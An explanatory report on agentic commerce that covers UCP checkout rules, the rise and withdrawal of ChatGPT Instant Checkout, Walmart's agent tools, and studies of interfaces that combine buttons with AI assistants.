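Since April, a shop has been able to attach a warning that the host must not hide or let the buyer dismiss. In UCP's example, a jar of nut butter carries an allergen notice. The host must show the notice next to that product, along with the warning symbol. A host that can't do this must send the buyer to the shop's page.

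The August version, which added sales by weight, also restricts silent changes to an order. If a buyer asks for 1.37 pounds of bananas from a shop that sells them by the quarter-pound, the shop may change the order to 1.25 pounds, but it must return the new quantity with an explanation. These rules help with terms and changes that the shop discloses, but only if the buyer reads the notice.

### The shop's checkout inside the chat

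The continue_url can open in the conversation or in a separate browser. In the conversation, the host loads the shop's own checkout page in a sandboxed iframe and exchanges messages with it, as described in the section on embedded pages in UCP's *Checkout Capability*.

The page first sends the host a message that it is ready and waits for a reply. In Shopify's *Embedded Checkout Protocol*, the checkout stays blank until the reply arrives. The page then notifies the host when the buyer can start using it, and after each change to the items, buyer details, delivery, payment, totals or error messages.

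Each of these reports contains the whole checkout. If the buyer removes the coffee and then changes the address, the second report still shows that the coffee is gone. MCP Apps leaves the contents of each report to the developer. UCP doesn't specify what the host passes to the model, so the host can have a current record while the agent works from an old one.

The reports could also protect the buyer from the shop. If the page adds a $30 warranty, the host receives the new list of items and total, and could warn the buyer before they pay, although UCP doesn't require it to.

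#### Agreeing who handles each step

The shop's page normally handles everything, but it can delegate some steps to the host. Users can then choose from addresses and cards they have saved in the AI application instead of typing them again.

The parties agree on these steps in three stages, and each stage can only shorten the list:

steps the shop allows ⊇ steps the host requests ⊇ steps the page accepts

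Suppose a shop allows the host to handle address selection, payment approval and outside links. The host asks to handle address selection and payment approval, but the shop's page accepts only payment approval, perhaps because the shop trusts this host with payments but needs its own address form for large deliveries. The buyer then picks an address on the shop's page and approves the payment in the host.

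The shop can allow different steps for different baskets, regions or hosts. A host isn't supposed to request a step that the shop hasn't allowed. If it does, the page still can't accept that step, because the final list may contain only steps that the shop has allowed and the host has requested.

Once the page accepts a delegation, it must send that step to the host, wait for the answer, and not show its own version of the step. The host must answer every request, even if the buyer cancels. Without these rules, the buyer might see two payment forms or none.

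#### A delegated payment, and a refusal

Suppose the page has delegated both the choice of card and the approval of the payment. The purchase then goes like this:

1. The buyer presses "Change Payment Method" on the shop's page, which asks the host for a card.
2. The host shows the saved cards. The buyer picks a Visa card ending in 1111.
3. The host sends the page the card's description and last four digits, but nothing that could charge it.
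4. The buyer submits the order on the shop's page, which asks the host for a payment token.
5. The host shows its payment screen, and the buyer approves with a fingerprint or a PIN.
6. The host sends the token. The shop takes the payment and reports the completed order.

If the buyer closes the payment screen in step 5, the host sends back a cancellation error and the shop receives no token. The error is recoverable, so the checkout stays open and the buyer can try again or choose another card.

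The host must not release a token just because the page requested one. Otherwise a dishonest shop could request payment when the buyer hasn't pressed anything. The host can also reject a request that didn't follow an action by the buyer.

### Going back, failing and starting again

#### Returning to the agent

The host may send the buyer back to the agent at any time, for example to add something to the basket. After this handback, the agent can read the current checkout from the shop, so the buyer doesn't need to describe what they did.

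The agent has to read the current checkout before changing anything. Suppose the buyer reduces an order from three lamps to two on the shop's page, then asks the agent to add a bulb. If the agent adds the bulb to its old copy of the checkout and sends that as an update, it will restore the third lamp.

The April release also added baskets that persist before checkout, according to UCP Checker's *UCP v2026-04-08 Spec Update*. Shopify advises agents to edit the basket while the buyer is still deciding, and to create a checkout only when the buyer is ready to purchase.

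#### When the bank has to check the buyer

Many card payments need a further check by the buyer's bank, such as a code or an approval in its app, usually through a system called 3-D Secure. On an embedded page, the shop can send the buyer to the bank and back. The August release added a way for a host to handle the check when the order comes from its own screen. UCP's *Payment Authentication Extension* and *Payment 3DS Challenge Action* describe the process.

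The host sends the order, and the shop accepts it but doesn't complete it yet. The shop's reply includes an "action" with the address of the bank's verification page. The host opens that page in a separate frame and blocks the rest of the checkout until the buyer has finished. The host can't change the basket or send a new order while the shop is processing this one.

When the buyer finishes, the page signals that it is done, but the bank may have refused the payment. The host has to request the result from the shop, and can keep checking for up to 30 seconds.

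If the buyer closes the bank window, the host queries the shop once to see whether the check went through anyway. The host can't reopen the same check, but the shop can issue a new one. If there is no other way to continue, the host should send the buyer to the continue_url, and it may try to cancel the checkout only if that fails too.

The extension is optional. Shopify announced support for the August version but kept the same capabilities, so a shop can use the latest UCP without offering this kind of bank check.

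#### When the connection fails

If the first exchange between the host and the embedded page fails, for example because the host can't confirm where the page came from, the host must close the page and may then redirect the buyer to the continue_url. If a fatal error occurs later, such as a login that the page can't renew, UCP's *Embedded Protocol (EP)* requires the host to redirect the buyer if the shop has supplied an address. A shop that doesn't support embedding uses a redirect from the start.

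A lost reply is a more dangerous failure. If the connection drops after the host sends the order, sending it again might buy a second armchair. The draft of the next version of UCP's *Checkout Capability* tells the host to read the checkout first. If that doesn't show whether the order went through, the host may resend the identical request with the same unique number, to avoid a double charge.

#### Cancelling, running out of time and changing a finished order

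A host should be able to cancel any checkout that isn't already completed or cancelled. But a buyer might press "cancel" just as the shop places the order, so the host must wait for the shop to confirm the cancellation before telling the buyer that it worked.

A checkout expires six hours after it is created unless the shop sets another time. This is much longer than the American visa form allows, but always-on agents such as Dots may need more time. If an agent prepares an order at 9:00 and texts the user for approval, the checkout will have expired by the time the user reads the message after work at 17:00. The agent then has to create a new checkout, and the price may be different.

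After the shop places the order, nobody can change the checkout, so it remains a reliable record of what the buyer agreed to. Refunds, returns and exchanges go into a separate order record. A buyer who notices the wrong delivery day after paying has to ask the shop to change the order, and whether it does depends on its policy. UCP also requires the shop to send a confirmation email, so the buyer has a record outside the chat.

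### How often shops send the buyer to their own page

Nobody appears to have published figures on how often UCP purchases require escalation. The best evidence is Shopify's documentation, which suggests that escalation is the normal route. For most partners that refer buyers from Shopify's product catalog, every checkout response has the state `requires_escalation`, and the buyer finishes the purchase on the shop's page.

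This is true even when the order is complete. The shop may need information its API can't accept, or the buyer may not have opted in to buying through that channel. For these partners, the figure is therefore close to 100% whatever the buyer orders, so it is a poor guide to how many purchases would need a person if the host had full access.

CartAI, which provides checkouts for agents, reported in *Seeking guidance on `complete_checkout` for agentic commerce platform* that its test orders with live Shopify merchants had reached `ready_for_complete`. Shopify then rejected every attempt to place the orders because the requests lacked the buyer's IP address. This was a technical fault, not an escalation, but it shows that a checkout can be ready while the host still can't complete it.

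A useful measure would count only the handoffs in which the buyer supplied something that the agent or host couldn't. It would include choosing a delivery window that the API doesn't offer, but not pressing "Place order" on a page that the agent had already filled in, if the host could have shown the same button. Hosts already receive a severity with each escalation, so they could start by publishing how often each severity level occurs.

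### Shops that escalate too often, and buyers who don't read

UCP doesn't limit how often a shop can hand a purchase to the buyer. The shop has to cite missing input or a need for review, but nobody checks whether the reason is good. The shop may want buyers on its own page, where it can promote other products or ask them to join a loyalty scheme. It also cares about sales, and the results of ChatGPT Instant Checkout give some idea of whether buyers finish more purchases in the chat or on the shop's site.

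Frequent escalation has a benefit, however, because a shop that sends the buyer to its own page doesn't have to trust every host to get the buyer's authorisation for payment. When a host sends an ordinary order, the shop can't tell whether a person pressed the button. Shopify offers the final step as a tool that an agent can call, with an instruction to use it only after the buyer has authorised payment. A host could connect that tool to its model without a proper review screen, and the model could then buy something by mistake.

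The shop's page can also mislead the buyer. Participants in Tang and colleagues' study often missed pre-ticked boxes and hidden terms. A deterministic checkout can contain both, so the rule protects buyers from a model's mistakes at the last step but not from deceptive design by the shop.

The protocol also can't make buyers read the order. Even a buyer who reads it may lack the information to spot a mistake, as people did in Hossain and colleagues' experiment. A shop doesn't have the buyer's original request, so its page can show that the shoes are size 9 but not that the buyer asked for size 8. The host has the request and could display it next to the order before the buyer pays.

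## ChatGPT Instant Checkout and the return to merchants' own checkouts

UCP lets a shop bring the buyer to its own page for the last step. OpenAI initially kept the buyer in the chat for the whole purchase. It launched Instant Checkout in September 2025 and pulled back from it six months later, days after Walmart disclosed that people completed purchases in the chat much less often than on its website.

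### How Instant Checkout worked

OpenAI's *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025) announced the feature together with the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), an open standard that OpenAI developed with the payments company Stripe. Like UCP, ACP carries messages between an AI application and a shop. Suppose a user asks for a gift for someone who loves ceramics, and ChatGPT shows a $24 mug from an Etsy seller. Going by OpenAI's announcement and Search Engine Land's *Instant Checkout in ChatGPT brings agentic commerce to life*, the purchase went roughly like this:

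1. The user taps "Buy".
2. ChatGPT notifies the seller's system, which returns the delivery options.
3. ChatGPT shows the options and the user picks one.
4. The user confirms the order, the address and the card. ChatGPT subscribers can use the card they already pay OpenAI with.
5. ChatGPT sends the seller the order and a payment token that works only for that seller and that amount.
6. The seller accepts or declines the order, takes the payment and ships the mug.

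The buyer approved the purchase on OpenAI's screen, but the seller remained the "merchant of record", the business legally responsible for the sale. The merchant of record normally collects sales tax, and according to OpenAI's announcement, the seller also handled returns and customer support, so a buyer whose mug arrived broken had to contact a seller whose website they might never have seen.

Merchants paid OpenAI a small fee on each sale. OpenAI said that products with Instant Checkout got no preference in the results. However, when several merchants sold the same product, offering Instant Checkout was one factor in how they were ranked.

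### Few merchants, one item at a time

When Instant Checkout launched, people in the United States could buy from American Etsy sellers. OpenAI announced that more than a million Shopify merchants were "coming soon". According to Built In's *OpenAI Equips ChatGPT With Online Shopping Capabilities*, Shopify would let each merchant choose between Instant Checkout and its own store. Few Shopify merchants went live, and The Keyword later described the feature as connected to a "limited roster" of merchants.

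The variation in shops' rules that Handa described was probably harder to accommodate than payment. OpenAI said that a merchant already using Stripe could accept agent payments by adding as little as one line of code.

Walmart was the most prominent retailer to try Instant Checkout. In October 2025, it announced that customers planning meals or restocking the house could "simply chat and buy" (Walmart, 2025). Walmart began in November with about 200,000 products, according to *Walmart drops OpenAI checkout and deploys Sparky on AI platforms* (Albu, 2026).

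Instant Checkout handled one item per purchase, which made it awkward for buying meals and household supplies. Someone who wanted pasta, sauce and cheese had to place three orders. Briefly's *Walmart's ChatGPT checkout flopped. Here's what comes next*, a summary of a PPC Land report, says that shoppers feared receiving several packages instead of one.

### Walmart's conversion figure

Axios' *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results* (2026) reported that Walmart's conversion rate was three times lower for purchases completed inside ChatGPT than for those that redirected the buyer to Walmart's website. The figure comes from an interview that Daniel Danker, the Walmart executive in charge of product and design, gave to WIRED. PPC Land dates the interview's publication to 18 March 2026.

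The conversion rate, or the share of potential buyers who complete a purchase, was about a third as high inside ChatGPT as among people who clicked through to Walmart. The lower rate is for Instant Checkout, but Briefly's summary mistakenly reports it as Sparky's. Sparky is Walmart's own shopping assistant, which replaced Instant Checkout.

Shoppers were not randomly assigned to the two checkouts, so the two groups may have differed from the start. They may also have been buying different things. PPC Land describes the figure as comparing products sold inside the chatbot with products that required a click to Walmart's site. If the products that required a click included more impulse purchases, they would have converted better under any checkout.

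The in-chat rate was probably also lowered by the one-item limit and by shoppers' greater familiarity with Walmart's own site. A regular Walmart customer has an address, a card and perhaps a membership saved there, while the "Buy" button in ChatGPT was only a few months old.

The comparison also depends on whom Walmart counted as a potential buyer, which Axios doesn't specify. Suppose ChatGPT shows 1,000 people a kettle with a "Buy" button and ten of them buy it, a conversion rate of 1%. It shows another 1,000 people a similar kettle with a link to the merchant's website. Of these, 200 click and six buy, which is 3% of the people who reached the website. The link then has three times the conversion rate but four fewer sales. People who click a link have already shown some interest, so a rate measured from the click will look better than one measured from when the product appears.

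Walmart had reasons to prefer its website, where it pays OpenAI no fee and keeps the cart and the loyalty scheme. Still, it had volunteered for the trial and could see sales from both the chat and its website. The figure is good evidence that this version of in-chat checkout worked badly for Walmart, but much weaker evidence that people dislike buying in a chat.

The conversion rate also doesn't measure how well buyers checked their orders. If someone sees on the confirmation screen that the kettle will arrive too late and leaves, the rate falls even though the screen worked as intended. A better test would show everyone the same product, randomly give each person a button or a link, and count both purchases per person and returns.

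### Merchants take back the last step

On 24 March 2026, less than a week after the WIRED interview, OpenAI announced that merchants would use their own checkouts while it concentrated on helping people find products. *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) explained that the first version of Instant Checkout "did not offer the level of flexibility that we aspire ...". OpenAI had at least begun to make this decision by 19 March, when Digital Commerce 360 (2026) reported that the company had already said it was rethinking checkout.

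TechInformed noticed that OpenAI's documentation still offered Instant Checkout to approved partners. ACP also remained in use, now mainly as a way for retailers such as Target, Best Buy and Wayfair to send ChatGPT their product data and promotions.

Two arrangements replaced the in-chat checkout. A retailer could build an app that runs inside ChatGPT, as Walmart did with Sparky, or have buyers check out on its own site. Shopify's merchants did the latter, and their stores open in a browser within ChatGPT.

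| | Instant Checkout | Walmart's app in ChatGPT | Shopify merchant's store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer's last step | Confirms order, delivery and card on ChatGPT's screen | Pays in Walmart's system | Completes the shop's own checkout page |
| Cart | One item | Walmart's cart, synchronised with the buyer's account | The shop's cart |
| Account | ChatGPT account, with a saved card | Linked Walmart account, with loyalty benefits | Whatever the shop offers |
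| Delivery options | Shop supplies them, ChatGPT shows them | Walmart | The shop |
| Tax and returns | The shop | Walmart | The shop |

The last row hardly changes because merchants had always been responsible for tax and returns. In March they regained control of the cart, the customer's account and the screen where the buyer decides.

Returning to merchants' own checkouts can mean more work for the buyer at first. Someone using Walmart's app has to sign in to Walmart, but can then use a saved address and card and buy the pasta, sauce and cheese in one order. Because the cart is synchronised, a buyer can also start in ChatGPT and finish on Walmart's site. A first-time customer of a small Shopify store benefits less from the change, since they may have to type in all their details.

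OpenAI doesn't explain in its announcement what information ChatGPT receives about a purchase the buyer completes on the merchant's page, so the chat's information about the purchase could differ from the shop's, as in the playlist example.

### The case for buying in the chat

Some retailers drew a different conclusion from Walmart's. On the day of OpenAI's announcement, Gap said people would be able to buy its clothes directly in Google's Gemini and in AI-powered search, using UCP. Axios called this an early test of whether shoppers' habits would change. Sephora was launching a ChatGPT app with its loyalty programme and personal recommendations, and planned to add checkout inside the app later.

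These decisions show that two large retailers still thought in-chat buying was worth trying after Walmart's figure became public. They don't show how well it worked, and Gap's decision concerns Google's checkout rather than OpenAI's.

The better argument is that Walmart tested an unfinished product. A Walmart executive, Guggina, told Fortune (2026) in January that the ChatGPT arrangement was in "very early days". OpenAI had promised carts with several items as the next step, but Walmart's shoppers didn't have them yet. A checkout that can't handle a week's groceries in one order would probably do badly on a website too.

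Walmart is also unusual because many of its customers already have accounts and trust the site, so moving them to an unfamiliar checkout was a disadvantage. The opposite could easily be true for a small Etsy seller, since a buyer who has never heard of the seller may prefer to pay in ChatGPT with a saved card. Sales figures from Etsy would help settle this, but neither Etsy nor OpenAI appears to have published any.

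### Results since March

There is little evidence on the replacements. In March, Digital Commerce 360 reported that a Walmart executive expected Sparky to bring "additive" sales through ChatGPT, meaning sales Walmart wouldn't otherwise have made. In November, *AI shopping agent drives 40% larger baskets, Walmart reveals* (Best, 2026) reported that Walmart said using Sparky had increased basket size by 40%.

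The 40% figure doesn't show whether the app in ChatGPT outsells Instant Checkout. It isn't specific to ChatGPT, since Sparky also runs on Walmart's website and in its mobile app. It also measures basket size rather than conversion, so it leaves out everyone who bought nothing. People with long shopping lists may simply be more likely to ask an assistant for help.

In December, PYMNTS's *Walmart Sees Higher Conversion Rates From AI Shoppers* (2026) reported that people who reach Walmart through AI shopping agents are more likely to buy, and that many have made up their minds before they arrive. This supports OpenAI's choice in March to have shoppers decide in the chat and pay at the merchant's own checkout. But it is also another reason to distrust the earlier comparison, because if people who click through from a chat have mostly decided already, they would convert well whatever the checkout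 looked like.

Gap and Sephora don't appear to have published conversion figures for their own projects.

### Late 2026: the shop's checkout, with OpenAI's payment approval

In November 2026, OpenAI's tools for businesses still focused on discovery. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Shifts ChatGPT Business Push to Discovery After Discontinuing Checkout Initiative* (2026) describes a hub where companies manage their profiles in ChatGPT, and business agents that answer customers' questions.

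Two days after that report, OpenAI returned to payments with ChatGPT Wallet, this time leaving the checkout with the merchant. The agent shops on the merchant's site, and the buyer approves the payment through OpenAI. *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that businesses keep control of pricing, delivery and returns, and that OpenAI takes no cut for now.

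The wallet also avoids some of the difficulty of signing up merchants one at a time. Its payment token has its own card number, expiry date and security code, so a shop can process it much like any other card. OpenAI describes it as a payment method that businesses can accept with their existing systems.

The agent still has to use the website. Walmart considers this a poor way for agents to shop because its customer site can be slow and error-prone for them, according to EconoTimes' *Walmart Prepares AI Shopping Gateway With Customer Purchase Controls* (2026). Walmart's *Making It Possible for Agents to Shop on Behalf of Customers* (2026) therefore announced a separate entry point for agents, the Walmart Agent Gateway, which was to begin as a test for companies and developers.

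Walmart also announced Agent Profiles. A customer registers each assistant as a separate profile in their Walmart account, and can either approve every purchase or let the agent buy without approval up to a limit, such as $50 or $200. The Straits Times' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers* (2026) adds that the agent's purchases appear separately from the customer's own, which should make a wrong order easier to find. As with AP2's open mandates, the agent can still buy the wrong thing within the limit.

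In a little over a year, Walmart went from letting OpenAI run checkout to setting the terms on which any agent may complete a purchase. Other companies don't let outside agents complete purchases at all. Amazon has blocked Meta's Muse and sued the AI company Perplexity over purchases made through its browser agent. United Airlines said in November that it would stop agents from booking tickets, so travellers whose agents find a United flight will have to book it themselves.

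## One application with both buttons and an agent

A company that keeps outside agents from completing purchases can still put its own agent in its application, next to the ordinary menus and forms. If the agent gets stuck or picks the wrong date, the user can take over with those controls.

### EmbeWebAgent: a page that lists its functions for the agent

Ma, Fare and colleagues (2026), in *EmbeWebAgent*, describe a way to add an agent to an application that a company already runs. They work at IBM Research and the University of Oxford. Most web agents have to work out what each button does from a screenshot or from the page's code. A company can spare its own agent this guesswork, because its developers can change the page. With EmbeWebAgent, the page sends the agent three things:

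- **Labels.** Developers attach a short description to each useful element, such as "search box". They use ARIA, a web standard that also helps screen readers.
- **The page's address.** This identifies which part of the application is open.
- **A list of functions.** These are the actions the agent may take on that page, with the inputs each one needs.

Some functions are basic, such as clicking, typing or scrolling, while others combine several steps, such as adding an item to a list. The agent receives only the functions for the current page, which makes it less likely to try something that doesn't apply there. A general "click" function weakens this limit, though, because the agent could use it on any button whose label it can read.

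The demonstration needed about 150 lines of code to connect the page to the agent and about 200 for the list of functions. The framework worked with both React and Angular, two common toolkits for building web pages.

#### Checking a chemical

The demonstration application is for investigating whether a compound is a PFAS, a family of synthetic chemicals that persist in the environment and build up in the body. The user has a compound written in SMILES, a notation that encodes a molecule's structure as a line of text. They ask the agent to check whether the compound is a PFAS and write a short report.

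1. The page sends the agent its labels (a search box, an "Analyze" button and a "Reports" tab) and the functions for typing, clicking and moving between pages.
2. The agent types the compound into the search box, starts the analysis and opens "Reports".
3. A second agent runs a PFAS classifier through MCP and retrieves supporting evidence.
4. A third agent summarises the result in the chat.

The user sees the updated application as well as the summary. If they notice that the agent left off the last character of the compound, they can correct it in the search box and press "Analyze" themselves.

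The page sends the agent a new observation whenever its address changes, or when the agent or the user changes an element, so the user doesn't have to write a note about the correction, as they had to with Operator. But like an agent that finds the coffee missing from a grocery basket, this one can't tell why the user made the change.

The quality of the observation also depends on the labels. The label "search box" doesn't show what someone has typed there, so developers have to make the content available too. They maintain the labels and the list of functions by hand, and the agent may overlook an unlabelled new button.

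Ma and colleagues tested the agent with automated checks. Each check sends the agent a prepared page description and a request, then verifies that the agent calls the right function with the right inputs or opens the right page. For chat answers, the checks look for an exact match with the expected answer or have a model judge whether the meaning is the same. Some checks run over several turns.

These checks show whether the agent responds correctly to a given page, but not how well a person and an agent share a live page. The tests covered one application, with no users and no comparison with an agent that works from screenshots. It is still plausible that labels make an agent more reliable, since Yin and colleagues' agents did far better with text outlines than with screenshots.

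### When people click and when they ask

Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (2026), in *Delegating or Doing?*, studied what people do when an application has both buttons and an agent. They built a content management system, an application for managing a website's posts, users and permissions. Its forms and its AI assistant send requests to the same server API. An MCP server turns the API's functions into tools for the assistant, which ran on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

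After the assistant completes an action, the application opens the page that shows the result, such as the user's profile after a profile update. The user can check the change there instead of relying on the assistant's description, and can correct it with the ordinary form. Because this check happens after the action, it can't prevent a mistaken deletion.

The participants were 73 undergraduates in three groups. One group had only the buttons. Another had the buttons and the assistant and was not told which to use. The last group also had both but was told to rely on the assistant as much as possible. Everyone did the same 16 tasks in the same order. The tasks included editing a post, creating a role, deleting a user and counting users by nationality.

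| Average per task | Buttons only | Both, free choice | Both, told to prefer the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 23 | 25 | 25 |
| Time, in seconds | 48.2 | 51.9 | 46.6 |
| Clicks | 10.0 | 8.1 | 5.7 |
| Pages opened | 2.1 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Scrolls | 10.5 | 7.9 | 8.4 |

People with the assistant clicked less but didn't finish significantly faster. One message can replace several clicks, but the user has to write it and wait for the reply.

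#### Who delegated, and what

Whether someone used the assistant depended more on the person than on the task. Differences between people accounted for about half of the variation in how many messages they sent. Even in the group told to prefer the assistant, some people used it for many tasks and others rarely or never. CowCorpus participants also differed widely in how often they intervened.

Participants sent the assistant an average of 0.39 messages per task for reading and for deleting records, 0.35 for creating them and 0.25 for updating them. A typical participant therefore did most tasks without the assistant.

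Dizon and colleagues expected people to delegate less when an action could destroy data, but found no sign of this. The differences between the four kinds of task could be due to chance. The test was weak because participants were following instructions in an application built for the study and had little to lose by deleting a record. Yan's participants did distinguish between harmless and risky actions when prompted about each one.

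Still, a company can't count on its users to avoid giving the agent dangerous tasks. Dizon and colleagues recommend previews, confirmations and undo options for the agent's actions that are at least as strong as those for the buttons. They also advise against making the assistant the default, since some people didn't use it even when directly told to.

#### What the study leaves out

The researchers counted clicks and messages but didn't analyse when people switched between them during a task, so the study doesn't show how often someone started with the assistant and then took over, or why. The researchers suggest "take over" controls as a future improvement but didn't test any.

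They also didn't report accuracy. A task ended when the form or the assistant called the right function on the server, or when the participant gave up, and the next task started immediately. Any time a participant then spent checking whether the assistant had changed the right record counted toward the next task. This hardly affects the average time over 16 tasks, but it hides how much checking people did.

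### A chatbot against a dashboard

A larger experiment suggests which tasks suit each kind of interface. Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) gave 134 managers in manufacturing and related industries either a chatbot or a dashboard of charts and filters, both with access to the same simulated factory data (*Neither Replacement nor Panacea*). The chatbot ran on GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, so a current model might do better, especially on the hardest task.

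| Task | Accuracy score, chatbot | Accuracy score, dashboard | Seconds, chatbot | Seconds, dashboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the day in May when the factory consumed the most | 93.3% | 85.7% | 81 | 118 |
| Choose the cutting machine that would benefit most from switching off when idle, and a second choice | 86.6% | 82.7% | 209 | 181 |
| Assign three specialist crews to three machines | 47.0% | 50.2% | 380 | 339 |

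The chatbot was clearly faster on the easiest task. The dashboard was faster on the other two, but those differences could be due to chance. The evidence on accuracy is weaker. Figliè and colleagues' main analysis found a small advantage for the chatbot on the easiest task, but a separate check found no reliable difference on any single task.

Managers found the chatbot less demanding than the dashboard in all three tasks, but the gap in the hardest task was less than half the gap in the easiest. This is probably because a dashboard shows many figures at once. Someone assigning crews has to compare stoppages, cycle times and defects across machines, and in a chat they have to scroll back or remember earlier answers. But everyone did the tasks in the same order, so practice with the dashboard may also have narrowed the gap.

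Some of the chatbot's speed came from the experiment's use of written tasks. Of the 64 people who used the chatbot, 29 pasted in at least part of a task's wording, and they finished about 59 seconds faster on average. A manager at work doesn't usually have a written question to paste. The scores for the hardest task also depend on which answer the researchers chose as correct, and they acknowledge that other answers may have been reasonable.

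People were no more willing to act on the chatbot's answer alone than on the dashboard's, but they were more willing to rely on the chatbot if they could check its answer with another analytical tool. An application with both a chatbot and a dashboard could provide that check by opening the chart behind the chatbot's answer. Figliè and colleagues recommend this kind of combination, but nobody in their experiment had both interfaces.

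### MAESTRO: changing the screen during the conversation

MAESTRO, the cinema-booking assistant described earlier, combines buttons with an agent. The buttons for the current step, such as choosing a film or a seat, stay on the left of the screen, and the conversation is on the right. The assistant rearranges the buttons based on what the person says.

Suppose a parent says that the film must be suitable for a child and, preferably, short. MAESTRO adds the age rating and running time to each film's button. It hides the unsuitable films, sorts the rest by length, highlights the shortest and asks whether the parent wants it. The parent can accept, click another film, or press "Show All" to bring back the hidden ones.

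Hiding options is the riskiest of these changes. If the assistant treats "I'd like IMAX" as a requirement, the cinemas without IMAX disappear, and the user may not think to look for them. MAESTRO reduces this risk by instructing the assistant to treat an ambiguous wish as a preference, which affects the order or highlighting of options but doesn't hide any.

MAESTRO learns preferences only from what people say. If someone clicks on an IMAX cinema without explaining why, it doesn't record a preference for IMAX. DuetUI, by contrast, treats clicks as instructions. MAESTRO's approach avoids reading too much into a click, but it can leave the assistant with a record of what the user selected and no record of what mattered to them.

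#### Finding the right step to go back to

MAESTRO decides which earlier step to suggest returning to by counting the alternatives left at each one. Suppose a family needs four adjacent seats and the chosen showing has none. They can only go on Saturday, so changing the date won't help, but another suitable cinema is available. MAESTRO therefore suggests returning to the choice of cinema. If the family later drops a requirement, MAESTRO also reopens the routes that had failed because of that requirement.

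However, the assistant can't look ahead to later steps. Several participants asked for a showtime with enough adjacent seats, but the assistant couldn't check the seats until it reached seat selection. It could help only after they had found that a showtime didn't have them.

#### What the experiment found

Thirty-three students used both MAESTRO and a comparison assistant, each by text and by voice. The comparison assistant had the same cinema data and could also press the buttons, but it gave advice only in messages. In each task, exactly one booking met every essential requirement, and participants had to go back two or three times to find it.

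| Average per task | Comparison, text | MAESTRO, text | Comparison, voice | MAESTRO, voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful bookings | 61% | 76% | 67% | 76% |
| Essential requirements unmet | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| Choices along the way that broke a requirement | 1.76 | 1.00 | 1.12 | 1.00 |
| Time, in seconds | 349 | 403 | 406 | 467 |
| Messages from the assistant | 30 | 49 | 37 | 56 |

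The drops in unmet requirements and in unsuitable choices along the way were statistically significant, but the differences in success rate and time were not. About a quarter of the bookings made with MAESTRO still failed, so changing the screen doesn't remove the need to check the order before paying.

Nineteen participants liked using MAESTRO by text best. Using it by voice was more of a burden, because people couldn't interrupt while it described each change to the screen. Lee and colleagues suggest showing such changes without announcing them.

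The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rearranging the buttons. MAESTRO kept them in a separate panel, while the comparison assistant mixed them into the chat, where new messages could push them out of view. Some participants preferred MAESTRO for its side-by-side layout, so a fixed panel alone might have produced part of the improvement.

### Compared with an interface inside a general chat

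An agent inside the company's application can more easily keep track of the person's work. In Dizon and colleagues' system, a click and a message both change the same record on the server, and the assistant can read that record before it acts. With MCP Apps, the assistant depends on the interface to report each relevant click.

Sharing the data doesn't prevent every conflict. If a user is halfway through editing a post when the agent saves a different version, one of them may overwrite the other's work. The application needs a rule for this, such as refusing to save a change based on an old version. None of these experiments tested a user and an agent editing the same thing at once.

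Familiar controls help people who already use the application. An office worker who edits posts every day can fix the agent's mistakes without learning anything new. A traveller who books with a hotel once a year gains much less, and may find it easier to stay in a chat they use every day.

#### When a task involves several companies

The arrangement works less well for tasks like the conference trip. If the conference moves from Tuesday to Wednesday, the airline's agent can change the flight, but the hotel booking is in another company's system. The traveller has to open the hotel's application, explain the change to a second agent and make sure the dates match.

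The order of the changes can matter too. If the airline charges a fee to move the flight and the hotel then turns out to be full on Wednesday, the traveller has paid for a change they can't use. An agent in a general chat, with access to both companies' tools, could check the hotel before changing the flight, but it would still have no single way to undo both bookings.

A company can connect its agent to outside tools, as Ma and colleagues did with the PFAS classifier, but the company decides which ones. An airline might add a partner hotel chain, but it has little reason to add a rival airline with a better flight.

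#### Letting the browser's agent use each site's functions

WebMCP, a proposed web standard, could make this easier. It lets any website publish a list of functions for an agent in the user's browser to use, much like the list in EmbeWebAgent. Google (2026) invites developers to try it on their own sites, starting with Chrome 149. The functions run visibly on the page, and a site can ask the user to confirm a sensitive action such as a purchase.

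The agent belongs to the browser, so it could copy the new date from the airline's site to the hotel's. The traveller would still have each company's buttons and could take over on either site. But the sites would have to cooperate, and an airline that doesn't want agents to book tickets could leave that function out.

The agent also has to visit a site to find out which functions the site offers, so it can't search for every hotel that lets agents change a booking. Google designed WebMCP mainly for a browser on the user's own computer with a person present, so it suits a traveller who is at the screen better than one who has left an always-on agent such as a Dot to rearrange the trip overnight.

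A company can also combine WebMCP with an interface inside a chat. The Agentic AI Foundation gives the example of a shop that publishes a product comparison function on its website and provides a comparison screen through MCP Apps. The person can adjust the options on that screen while the agent does the supporting work.
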